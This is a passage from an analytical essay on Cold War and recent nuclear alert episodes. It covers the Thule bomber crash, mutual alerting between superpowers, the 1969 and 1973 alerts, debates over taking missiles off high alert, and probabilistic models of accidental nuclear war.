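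The third step alone would have recreated the conditions of November 1961, except that SAC would have had no bomber crew to ask. A nuclear explosion would have been far more convincing as a sign of attack, but it was much less likely, given how the bombs behaved. In either case, officers could have checked the other early-warning radars, in Alaska and England, which would have shown no missiles. They might still have suspected sabotage, or a first strike meant to blind the warning system. In 1961 SAC's crews started their engines and waited, and SAC would probably have begun the same way in 1968. The argument therefore explains well how a crash could have caused a false alarm, but it is much weaker on how that alarm could have led to war.

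Such a backup is worthwhile only if it settles more false alarms than it creates. In a little over six years, the watch over Thule helped settle one known false alarm and led to one crash that might have caused another. On that record, it's hard to call the watch a success or a failure.

SAC could have had most of the benefit with much less of the risk by flying the Thule watch without hydrogen bombs, which the crew did not need to observe the radar. It recognised this after the crash. In 1969 bombers were still flying the watch, but without nuclear weapons and outside Greenland's airspace. An unarmed aircraft could still have hit the radar, but it could not have set off the Bomb Alarm System with a nuclear explosion. Much of the danger therefore came from using one aircraft both as a weapon and as a check on whether to use weapons, rather than from redundancy itself. Perrow identified parts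 with several functions as a source of interactive complexity.

### Why the flights stopped

Strategic Air Command (SAC) ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert bombers the day after the Thule crash. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) calls the accident the final straw for the airborne alert programme. SAC's history says that Palomares and Thule contributed but "alone were insufficient" to end it. It also cites rising costs and the growth of the missile force, which could now survive an attack and respond quickly.

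Judging by the year-end counts, both accounts seem partly right. Costs and missiles made airborne alert dispensable, and the accidents probably determined when it ended. SAC had already cut the number of bombers aloft from 12 at the end of 1965 to 3 at the end of 1966, well before Thule. The number of missiles on alert rose from 143 at the end of 1962 to 955 at the end of 1967, and SAC also needed bombers and crews for the war in Vietnam. But the big cut in bombers aloft came in the year of the Palomares crash, and the order to remove the weapons came within a day of Thule.

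The Thule crash was also a diplomatic embarrassment. Denmark banned nuclear weapons from its territory, including Greenland, and the crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish national election. The US embassy in Copenhagen urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule, wording that hid the fact that armed bombers flew over Greenland every day.

SAC relied on missiles and on bombers waiting on the ground instead of airborne alert. In 1968 it revived its plan to disperse bombers in a crisis, and in 1969 it began testing smaller permanent detachments at extra bases. It could still fly armed patrols, and did so again for Nixon's secret alert in October 1969.

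Bombers on ground alert also had accidents. In December 1964, during an alert exercise in Indiana, a taxiing B-58 was hit by the jet blast of the aircraft ahead, slid off an icy taxiway and caught fire. One man died and part of the bomber's nuclear weapon burned. But ground alert avoided the risks of running out of fuel in flight, as had happened over California, and of colliding with a tanker, as had happened over Spain. Any fire would also happen at a base with its own fire crews. SAC kept nuclear-armed bombers on ground alert until 28 September 1991.

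## When two adversaries' alerts act on each other

Soviet intelligence closely watched SAC's bombers, and American intelligence did the same with Soviet forces. An alert on one side could therefore prompt an alert on the other, even if every radar, aircraft and crew worked properly. Bracken thought that by the 1980s satellites and listening posts had joined the two arsenals into "a single gigantic nuclear system". No single commander could order that whole system to stand down.

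### How one alert leads to another

Suppose country A fears an attack and disperses its bombers. Country B's sensors detect the movement almost at once, but not the reason for it. Dispersed bombers are harder to destroy, and they may also be readier to attack. A wrong guess could be disastrous, so B's commanders take precautions of their own. A's sensors then detect these precautions, which look like evidence for A's original fear.

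Many alert measures are ambiguous in this way.

| Measure | Why a cautious commander orders it | What an opponent may suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing bombers | One attack can no longer destroy them all | The bombers are leaving their bases because their own side is about to strike |
| Stopping training flights | Mechanics can fuel and arm the aircraft | Crews are loading the bombers for an attack |
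| Radio silence | An enemy cannot overhear or locate the units | The units are hiding their preparations |
| Sending missile submarines to sea | They are safer there than in port | They are moving within range of their targets |

The exchange can also start with a false alarm. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how one side raises its readiness while it checks a warning, the other side responds, and the response seems to confirm the warning. If Soviet forces had visibly reacted to US preparations during the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, American officers would have had a second piece of evidence that looked independent but was caused by the first.

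Bracken compares mutual alerting to the summer of 1914, when the alerts of the European armies "acted like ratchets" that could not turn back towards peace. He stresses that everything worked as planned that summer. Unlike Perrow's accidents, mutual alerting can escalate without a broken part or a mistake. Lowering an alert is also harder than raising it, because a country that stands down first returns its bombers to a few vulnerable bases while its opponent is still ready. Bracken imagines the process continuing until the superpowers attack each other's submarines or satellites, or people flee the cities. By then leaders might think they can only choose between striking first and striking second.

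Simple arithmetic shows why some exchanges would die out and others grow. Suppose that each side answers the other's latest move with one *g* times as large. A first move of size 1 then leads to replies of *g*, *g*², *g*³ and so on. If *g* is below 1, all the moves together add up to

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

The total is 2 if *g* is 0.5, and 10 if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the replies never shrink and both forces end up at their highest alert level. These numbers are only illustrations. In these terms, Bracken claims that *g* is small in peacetime but rises steeply once alerts pass some threshold.

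### Soviet submarines and American bombers in 1978

Bracken's example of two forces reacting to each other ended peacefully. In April 1978, two Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles moved unusually close to the east coast of the United States. From there they could have hit bomber bases, command centres or Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with its underwater listening network. The United States raised the alert level at several SAC bases and then dispersed the bombers, to "let the Soviets know that we know". The submarines soon returned to their usual stations farther out in the Atlantic.

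Bracken says only that Soviet satellites or other sensors "apparently" detected the dispersal, and the submarines may have left for another reason. If they left because of the bombers, each side understood the other correctly. Bracken thinks this was possible because there was no wider alert. Soviet observers could see that American bombers were moving while American submarines in port were not, so the dispersal looked like a limited response to a single threat. He argues that in a crisis, the same dispersal might have suggested that the bombers were about to attack.

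### Signals that no leader had chosen

The United States and the Soviet Union both raised their nuclear alert levels in October 1962, although the Soviet Union did not go as high, according to Burr and Kimball. No government had planned some of the Western measures that Soviet intelligence could have noticed. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, and General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had agreed not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking Moscow. Several of Norstad's subordinates raised readiness anyway at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. The head of Britain's Bomber Command extended an unrelated exercise and later prepared his nuclear forces to launch within 15 minutes, without authorisation from Macmillan or the defence minister. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out that Soviet intelligence would probably have seen all these measures as one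 coordinated plan.

SAC sent another unintended signal by failing to change a bomber route in time. In August 1962 a nuclear-armed B-52 flew off course and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. Planners chose a less provocative route, but the orders to use it had not gone out by October, so bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis.

### The brief alert of May 1960

Khrushchev walked out of the Paris summit in May 1960 to protest the flight of an American U-2 that Soviet forces had shot down. Senior American officials worried that he might move against the United States or its European allies. Defense Secretary Gates raised the alert from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 as a "prudent" step, in Burr and Kimball's account, and not as a threat. Smithsonian magazine describes the alert as worldwide but very brief, and neither account mentions a Soviet response.

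This is weak evidence against Bracken's theory, because the Soviet Union had few ways to respond in kind. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* explains that the Soviet Union did not routinely keep armed bombers on alert. Until the early 1970s, it also had no warning system that would let it put missiles on alert.

### Nixon's secret alert of October 1969

Nixon intended his 1969 alert as a signal, but historians still disagree about what he meant by it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified files found no definitive answer. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to pressure North Vietnam, or to deter a Soviet strike on China during the two countries' border dispute.

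The Vietnam explanation has more support. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) cites the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, who wrote that Kissinger was using "signal-type activity" to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. In a directive from the planning stage, the Pentagon also said the United States should appear ready for any eventuality around 1 November, Nixon's deadline for progress in the peace talks.

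The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969) ordered SAC to stop all training flights from 8 a.m. on 13 October. Flying resumed on 18 October and stopped again on 25 October, and the armed patrols over Alaska followed from 27 to 30 October. Mechanics loaded other bombers with nuclear weapons and left them ready to fly, but without crews aboard. The Navy kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could, and an American destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship. Wheeler (1969), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, proposed phasing the measures so that the signals reaching Moscow would intensify, which means the Pentagon was planning one side of an escalation in advance.

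#### How secrecy affected safety

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge the operation ineffective and dangerous, and say it "produced the worst of all worlds". Commanders contributed to the problem by fighting some of the president's orders, ignoring or only partly obeying others, and carrying out some more vigorously than he had asked, as suited their own organisations. Sagan and Suri conclude that the alert was "loosely coupled" to the president's orders. This made it possible to catch mistakes, but it also let officers who did not know the signal's purpose help decide what Moscow would see.

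The Pentagon asked the commanders to suggest measures but did not tell them what the operation was for. SAC's officers could only guess that it concerned Vietnam. Even Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird afterwards that he could not easily measure its success because "the objectives of the test are unknown". An officer who doesn't know the objective cannot judge whether a measure is worth the risk, even if he can judge how risky it is.

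Some of the safety management did work. Admiral John McCain, the Pacific commander, advised against extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because of the risk to the aircraft, and Pentagon planners ruled them out. Intelligence officials also noticed that the alert would overlap with High Heels, a worldwide exercise in which commanders practised nuclear war procedures. Soviet listeners might have picked up an exercise message calling for the use of nuclear weapons just as real bombers stopped training and units went silent. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that this "could cause a hazardous situation". The exercise traffic could also have delayed urgent messages about how Soviet forces were reacting.

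According to Burr, Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird cut High Heels back to officials in the Washington area. SAC and ADC had failed to spot this kind of clash when they planned to disperse aircraft to the same airfields. Officials caught the 1969 clash because those who knew about the exercise also knew about the alert, which would have been less likely under tighter secrecy.

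#### What Moscow did

By 22 October the Joint Chiefs had learned that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden. They recommended continuing the naval exercise, presumably to keep Moscow's attention. A Soviet reaction counted as success in this operation, although in Bracken's theory it is a reason for caution.

The CIA memorandum *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (27 October 1969) reported no sign of acute Soviet concern and no general alert. Few Soviet or Chinese measures were unusual enough to count as possible responses. On 21 October, for example, two Soviet missile ships turned back in the Red Sea, probably in part because of the American ships. But Somalia's president had been assassinated on 15 October and a coup took place there the day the ships turned back, so the CIA thought they were responding to the local situation. China had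 gone on alert, and the CIA did not know why.

The CIA's analysts had the timetable of the American alert and still struggled to tell which foreign moves were responses to it. Soviet analysts had to interpret the American moves without that timetable. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found the alert pointless or not credible, because there was no crisis between the two countries at the time. That would explain why nothing escalated, but it also means we can learn little from the alert about how Moscow would have behaved in a real crisis.

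### The DEFCON 3 alert of October 1973

The alert during the Arab-Israeli war is a better test, because the first two steps of Bracken's sequence did take place. American intelligence reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that the pattern of Soviet supply flights had changed. Kissinger and his colleagues responded by raising the American alert level to DEFCON 3. Kissinger feared a spiral of moves and counter-moves if Soviet troops arrived in Egypt. According to Burr and Kimball, the Soviets were "disconcerted" by the American alert but did not react, so the sequence stopped.

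The most visible change on the American side was in the bombers. On Guam, one B-52 crew prepared two bombers for other crews and then went on alert with a third. The National Security Archive reports that 99.5 per cent of American land-based missiles were on high alert, but they were kept at high readiness in ordinary times too.

The alert made little difference at sea, because the American and Soviet fleets in the Mediterranean were already "nose to nose", as one American pilot told Smithsonian magazine. He and his colleagues circled over the Soviet ships at 15,000 feet, watching for the smoke of a missile launch so that they could report it before they died. A mistake there could have started a battle, but that danger came from the crisis and would have existed at any DEFCON.

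On 25 October, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The duty officer recognised the mistake and recalled them before anyone took off. This could have happened on any day when bombers were on ground alert, so strictly speaking the raised alert level did not create the risk. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation is more concerned about what Soviet commanders might have concluded if the bombers had taken off during a worldwide alert. Those commanders may never have known about the false alarm.

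Kissinger had expected the alert to stay secret, but word spread quickly from military units to the press. Burr (2009) notes that *The New York Times* soon explained the DEFCON scale to its readers. The publicity embarrassed the White House because critics linked the alert to the Watergate scandal. But it may have made the signal easier to interpret, since anyone in Moscow could read that DEFCON 3 was two steps below the highest level. SAC returned to normal on 26 October, more than three weeks before the Sixth Fleet did, so this alert did not behave like a ratchet.

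### What the missing Soviet evidence leaves open

None of these accounts shows a Soviet nuclear alert in reply to the American alerts of 1960, 1969, 1973 or 1978. Moscow may have reacted calmly, or the evidence may still be secret. When Burr wrote about the 1969 alert in 2015, nobody had found any sign in Soviet memoirs that Moscow was aware of it. American censors had removed most of the CIA's list of Soviet moves because it drew on intercepted communications. As late as 2009, the US Air Force refused to acknowledge that the 1973 alert had taken place.

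A Russian reaction is easier to trace in January 1995, when radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. Its speed and altitude resembled those of an American submarine-launched missile, and its course seemed suitable for blinding Russian radars before a larger attack. Russia put its nuclear forces on full alert, although Norway had announced the launch in advance. Russian satellites showed no further launches, and the alarm ended. The episode supports the first part of Bracken's argument, that one side can mistake a harmless act for preparation and raise its readiness. The later steps, in which each side's alert prompts the other to raise its own, remain plausible, but none of these cases clearly shows them.

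### Taking missiles off high alert

American and Russian missiles can be ready to launch within minutes even when there is no crisis. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and one fired from a submarine may take much less. American sensors would need up to three minutes to detect a launch, and officers would then have three or four minutes to decide whether the warning was real. The president would have at most 12 minutes to decide how to respond. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, officers reportedly took eight minutes to assess two past false alarms and lost their posts for taking that long.

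The group therefore wants the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert and remove launch on warning from its war plans. If a missile takes several hours to launch, a ten-minute false warning cannot lead to a launch. Several retired commanders agree, as did William Odom, who recorded the missile warnings of 1978 and 1979 at the White House and later became a general. He called launching hundreds of warheads after a few minutes' thought "an absurd way to go to war".

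The group's preferred method uses a safety switch already in every silo. Maintenance workers turn it before they start work to prevent a launch command from igniting the missile's engine. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush took 450 older missiles off alert this way, and crews needed no more than two days.

#### The re-alerting race

Critics of taking missiles off alert reply that a country would want them back on alert in a crisis. If both sides had taken theirs off, each might hurry to restore them first. This would look like preparation for war, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. The US government gave this as its main reason for rejecting the idea in 2015.

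The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* reports figures from Blair that show how such a race might unfold. A team would need an hour to prepare and travel, an hour and a half at each silo, and about nine minutes to drive to the next. With two teams for every ten missiles, as Blair assumed, 90 of the 450 missiles then in service would be ready after two and a half hours, and all of them after about nine. US Strategic Command, which took over responsibility for the missiles from SAC, estimated in 1994 that a force of 580 would take four days.

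Advocates answer that nobody would need to race. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate, so there is no need to launch land-based missiles quickly. Even off alert, those missiles would make an attack harder, because an enemy would have to use warheads to destroy them. The Union of Concerned Scientists concludes that if war plans no longer included launch on warning, the missiles could stay off alert throughout a crisis and a race "could not occur".

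That conclusion is too strong. In 1969 and 1973 American leaders raised alert levels mainly to send a message, and a future president could order missiles back on alert for the same reason, whatever the war plans said. Crews would then hurry from silo to silo, switching off a safety device under pressure, much as Andrus's airmen rushed to ready their missiles at Malmstrom in 1962.

But the critics' argument also has a weakness, because the worst result of a completed race would be two missile forces on high alert, which is how the United States and Russia keep many of their missiles every day. Taking missiles off alert would replace a constant risk with a rarer one concentrated in crises. Whether that is better depends on how often leaders would order the missiles back on alert and how dangerous the hours would be when one side was readier than the other. The submarines reduce that second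 danger, since neither side could expect to escape retaliation by finishing first.

Removing the warheads or putting a heavy barrier over each silo would be easier for the other side to verify than turning the safety switch, and would take longer to undo. The switch is cheap and quick, and it would prevent a mistaken American launch, but it would do little to reassure Moscow because an opponent could not easily tell whether crews had turned it.

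### Alert levels since 2022

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on what he called a "special mode of combat duty". His defence minister reported that reinforced crews were on duty at the nuclear command posts. American officials said they saw no change in the weapons themselves, so the order seems to have affected staffing more than missile readiness. The United States left its own alert level unchanged and postponed a Minuteman missile test to avoid a misunderstanding. In October 1962, by contrast, the test launch at Vandenberg had gone ahead on schedule.

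In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that the United States and Russia each had roughly 900 warheads on high alert. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world total at about 2,100 in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian. The institute later counted 1,796 Russian warheads deployed on missiles and bombers, 78 more than a year earlier, while the American number did not rise (Stewart and Hallowell, 2026, *Putin boosts his stock of nuclear warheads to nine-year high*). Deployed warheads are not necessarily on high alert, so this increase does not show that Russia has shortened its launch times.

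In 2016 China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, although some in its military were arguing for an alert force and an early-warning system. By 2025 the Stockholm institute thought China might be keeping some warheads on missiles in peacetime. The Union of Concerned Scientists had warned that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new. If China adopts launch on warning, American and Russian commanders will also have to interpret the actions of a third force, whose routines they know less well than each other's.

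Large nuclear exercises continue, with the same ambiguity that worried American intelligence officials about High Heels. In October 2026 NATO went ahead with its annual nuclear exercise despite a recent Russian warning that Moscow could use nuclear weapons to defend its territory, according to National Security News' *NATO presses ahead with nuclear exercise despite Russia's warning* (2026). US Strategic Command began its own yearly exercise, Global Thunder, on 22 October and announced that it was routine and not a response to any other country. The Russian state outlet Vesti.ru reported the announcement in *Американские военные приступили к стратегическим учениям ядерной триады*. A country planning an attack could publish the same announcement, so Russian officers would still have to check it against their own sensor data.

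## How much risk an alert could add: models and a worked example

No nuclear war has started by accident, so researchers cannot count past cases to measure how much an alert adds to the risk. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) notes that nobody has assessed how likely the close calls of October 1962 were to lead to nuclear escalation. According to RAND, the US government does not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of a mistaken nuclear war. A few researchers have instead built models that combine counts of false alarms with assumptions about what leaders would do.

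### False alarms that outlast the time to decide

When NORAD's sensors pick up a possible threat, duty officers at the main command posts join a call named a missile display conference. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Marsh, 1985), includes NORAD's counts of calls about possible threats, which rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules on when to hold a conference. Only six alarms in those seven years led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. NORAD had never held a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

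Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to study what might happen in a crisis. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and cited evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into it. On that assumption, they estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

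Rough arithmetic shows how the figure could be so high. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 missile display conferences. If each had about a one in 30 chance of lasting longer than the time available for a decision, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 50 per cent.

Decision times vary greatly with the type of missile. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) bases its decision times on estimates by Wallace and colleagues. If American leaders saw signs of a long-range missile from Soviet territory, they would most likely have about 15 minutes if they waited for two kinds of sensor to agree, and 20 if they acted on one. For a missile from a nearby submarine, they would have practically no time with two kinds of sensor and about three minutes with one. If an average check takes three and a half minutes,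 the time-window formula implies that about 40 per cent of submarine alarms would still be unresolved after three minutes, but only one in 300 long-range missile alarms after 20. If one alarm in twelve seemed to come from a nearby submarine, that would be enough to produce the 50 per cent.

Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference as a false alarm, although NORAD resolved most of them by routine procedures. Marsh also objected that the model treated retaliation as automatic once an alarm had lasted too long, although a president would have to order it. The 50 per cent figure is the chance that a leader would face a severe unresolved alarm. Reading it as the chance of war would invite the same second objection, because the leader might still decide to wait.

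#### One sensor or two

Marsh compared two launch policies. Launch on warning allowed the president to fire after one type of sensor had reported an attack. Launch under attack, which Marsh says was American policy at the time, required reports from both satellites and radar. Marsh assumed one serious false alarm a year. With one type of sensor, the expected wait for an accidental war could then be as short as a year, if the president retaliated each time. With two, a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first for them to overlap long enough to launch. The chance of that is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, which gives an expected wait of at least 19,467 years.

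That number holds only if the two sensors fail independently. If one in a hundred false alarms affected both sensors at once, the expected wait would fall to about a century. Marsh wrote more generally that complexity protects only against isolated failures and "may amplify mistakes when forces are placed on alert".

A crisis could also remove the need for a second sensor. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of how NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack when any two gave positive signs. In a crisis, intelligence would already suggest that an attack was likely, so one faulty sensor could provide the second sign. NORAD was even prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. On Marsh's figures, dropping the second sensor shortens the expected wait almost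 20,000-fold.

### A model that separates calm from crisis

Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur, so their figure cannot be turned into a yearly risk. Barrett and colleagues set out to estimate a yearly risk for the United States and Russia. They used probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and spaceflight that estimates the chance of a disaster from the smaller failures leading to it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman considers the method promising for nuclear deterrence but says it needs much more research.

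Hellman's simpler estimate, in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), divides the route to war over Cuba into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. Barrett and colleagues took the crisis frequency from this estimate and replaced the later steps with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. In their tree, a mistaken launch requires a false alarm, its escalation to the president, and a decision to fire. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range.

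| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year; none or two threat assessment conferences | Data: NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Time to decide | From almost nothing to 25.5 minutes | Estimates by Wallace and colleagues |
| Chance of a crisis | 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 | Judgement: Hellman counted between one and three in 50 years |
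| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | One case, in 1962 |
| Chance that a leader fires on a serious false alarm in calm times | One in three on average | One case: Russia did not fire in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent, all equally likely | No cases |

The average result was a 2 per cent chance of mistaken nuclear war each year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. In a second version, where leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

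Crises therefore account for about half the total risk, although the inputs imply that they take up only about 14 hours in an average year. In this model, an hour of crisis is roughly 600 times as dangerous as an hour of calm. The assumed willingness to fire rises only from one in three to one in two, so nearly all of the increase comes from more false alarms reaching the leaders, in large part because the standard of evidence is looser.

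Dividing the crisis risk by the frequency of crises gives nearly four mistaken launches for every ten crises (two to six, given the rounding). This is close to Wallace and colleagues' 50 per cent but doesn't independently support it, because Barrett and colleagues reused Wallace's decision times and much the same alarm data. The estimate also depends heavily on the last row of the table. If leaders in a crisis would fire on one serious false alarm in 20 instead of one in two, the crisis risk would be ten times lower.

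We can't tell from history which value is right. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken war rule out only a yearly risk above 8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the risk were 2 per cent a year, there would be a nearly 50 per cent chance of going 37 years without one.

Better data would help, but NORAD has not published its false-alarm counts since the mid-1980s. One of Blair's studies of launch on warning was so highly classified that nobody has been able to find it, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The model also assumes that Russian systems behave much like American ones. Podvig (2025) says there is virtually no documentary evidence on Soviet and Russian accidents, though he thinks the most serious incidents are known.

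Expert estimates do not narrow the range much. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts estimated how imaginary crises in 2029 might escalate, with a nuclear alert by the adversary as one stage. They disagreed widely, even about whether the alert would come before or after the first 100 additional deaths. In March 2022, eight experienced forecasters estimated a Londoner's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon within a month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest. The Carnegie Endowment still concluded that making nuclear alerts less likely could be an important way to prevent all-out war.

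None of this work isolates the effect of the alert itself. Barrett and colleagues come closest when they suppose that both countries secretly take their forces off high alert half the time. The median yearly risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent, but only because they assume that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while forces are at lower readiness. The median falls further, to 0.3 per cent, if both countries instead move their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time.

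### A worked example

An invented example can separate the ways in which an alert might add risk. Suppose that in peacetime one dangerous fault occurs each year, such as a miswired alarm or a weapon loaded wrongly. Three independent safeguards stand between the fault and an accident, and each fails one time in 100. The chance of an accident is then

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million a year. Now suppose that an alert raises the rate of faults to 20 a year because crews are handling more weapons in unfamiliar places. Commanders waive one safeguard. The other two stay in force, but a tenth of their failures now have a common cause, such as exhaustion among the people responsible for both.

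The chance that both fail is the *βq* of the Malmstrom example, plus a small term for two separate failures that happen to coincide:

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

With a failure chance *q* of 0.01 and a shared portion *β* of 0.1, the sum is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. The air defence alert of 1962 lasted 36 days, about a tenth of a year, so the chance of an accident during such an alert would be

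20 × 0.00108 × 36/365 ≈ 0.0021

or about one in 470. That is as much risk as in some 2,100 quiet years.

| Change | Effect on the risk | Result without this change, in quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faults a year instead of one | 20 times | About 110 |
| One safeguard waived | 100 times | About 21 |
| A tenth of failures shared | About 11 times | About 200 |
| 36 days instead of a year | About a tenth | About 21,600 |

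The waiver raises the risk most, and its effect is larger when the safeguard it removes works well. Removing a safeguard that fails one time in 100 would let through 100 times as many accidents, while removing one that fails half the time would only double them.

The example's assumed 20-fold increase in faults is easier to compare with the historical record. Toton and Scouras report that SAC raised its airborne alert from 12 flights a day to 66 in October 1962, five and a half times as many. If dangerous faults rose in the same proportion, the example would give about 590 quiet years. But tired crews might make more mistakes per flight, so counting flights could understate the increase in faults.

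#### Common causes and extra checks

A common-cause failure limits how much protection extra safeguards can add. In the example, the shared cause defeats both remaining safeguards in one fault out of 1,000, and it would defeat ten safeguards exposed to it just as often. SAC's loss of its warning links in November 1961 was a failure of this kind.

Commanders also add checks during an alert, for example by putting extra staff on duty. Suppose they add one that fails one time in 100 and shares no cause of failure with the others. The risk falls from about 2,100 quiet years' worth to 21. But if the extra staff are as tired as everyone else and that exhaustion defeats their check too, the risk falls only to about 1,970 quiet years' worth. A rested officer at another base could therefore reduce the risk far more than several additional people in the same control room.

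With one fully independent check, the alert is still over 200 times as dangerous as 36 ordinary days. A second check would reduce that to about twice as dangerous, and a third would make the alert safer than the ordinary days. The same arithmetic can therefore support Sagan or the high reliability theorists, depending on whether alerts remove more protection than they add. That is an empirical question, and counting waivers and extra staff is not enough to answer it, because the effect of each depends on how often the affected safeguard fails and what it shares with the other safeguards.

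The example also covers only faults that get past a known list of safeguards. Toton and Scouras argue that a complex system can fail even when none of its components does. The clash between SAC's and ADC's dispersal plans in 1962 was such a hazard, and multiplying the failure rates of individual safeguards would not have revealed it.

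## Do near misses show danger or resilience?

In the worked example, an alert could be thousands of times as dangerous as the same number of ordinary days, or slightly safer, depending on how much protection commanders removed and how much they added. No alert has ended in a nuclear explosion or an accidental war, and some critics of Sagan think this settles the question. The near misses can support either side, because in each one something failed and something else prevented a disaster.

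### Four accidents in five weeks

McMullen and colleagues write that conditions at the dispersal bases around the Great Lakes "were not conducive to safety", and on the next page that the safety record there was "excellent". Both can be true, because a dangerous arrangement can last a few weeks without an accident. The "excellent" record also covers only one region's dispersal bases. The history mentions four aircraft accidents across the whole command during the alert.

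| Date | Aircraft | Outcome | Link to the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | F-106 landing at Hulman | Minor damage | Direct, because it was dispersing |
| 8 November | Fighter at Wurtsmith | Burned | Possible, because fuel came from an external tank and commanders could waive the limits on these |
| 10 November | F-102 flying from Paine Field | Aircraft and pilot missing | Unknown |
| 19 November | F-106 taking off at Duluth | Ran into the barrier | None that the historians saw |

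The F-102 was on what the history calls a tactical flight when it became overdue. Searchers followed up reports of flares, a parachute and a life raft but could confirm none of them. They stopped on 18 November because of bad weather and a lack of leads. The aircraft dispersed to Paine Field were F-106s, so the F-102 was not part of the dispersal. But nobody knew why it had disappeared, so a tired pilot or a postponed repair could have been the cause. The history does not mention what weapons it carried.

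In Florida, ADC and Navy aircraft flew more than 11,400 hours without an accident, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the alert. Suppose, for illustration, that such aircraft normally have ten accidents in every 100,000 flying hours. They would then have about a 32 per cent chance of flying 11,400 hours without one. If the alert had doubled the accident rate, the chance would still be about 10 per cent. The clean record is therefore about three times as likely if the alert left the rate unchanged as if it doubled it, which gives the optimists some support. The record is also weak evidence about nuclear safety, because the interceptors sent to Florida carried conventional weapons.

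We can infer even less from the lack of a nuclear accident in the Cuban alert. If each alert carried the one-in-470 risk of the worked example, a force would still have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 50 alerts without an accident. Ruling out a risk of that size with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1,400 alerts without an accident. Airborne alert, which ran for years, did have accidents that scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland.

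The California officers' crews had loaded, unloaded and ferried nuclear weapons in circumstances that the air defence system had never tested. Their division's historian called the safe outcome a cause for "heartfelt gratitude".

### Would officers mistake an accident for an attack?

Even if alerts cause more accidents, an accident need not start a war. A crew that drops a bomb while loading it knows what has happened and can tell headquarters. By this argument, routine practices that brought armed American and Soviet forces close together were more dangerous than the famous false alarms, because the other side could shoot back.

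Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, similarly separates "self-initiated" events, such as weapon accidents and sensor failures, from encounters between the two sides, such as American flights into Soviet airspace and incidents between ships. He wants to show which practices were dangerous and which were less so. He also has a category for accidents and sensor failures during a crisis, including "cascading accidents", an idea he credits to Sagan and Blair.

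The record partly supports the argument that near misses show resilience. Officers recognised the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 as errors in time, but they weren't sure the Moorestown warning was false until after the predicted time of impact.

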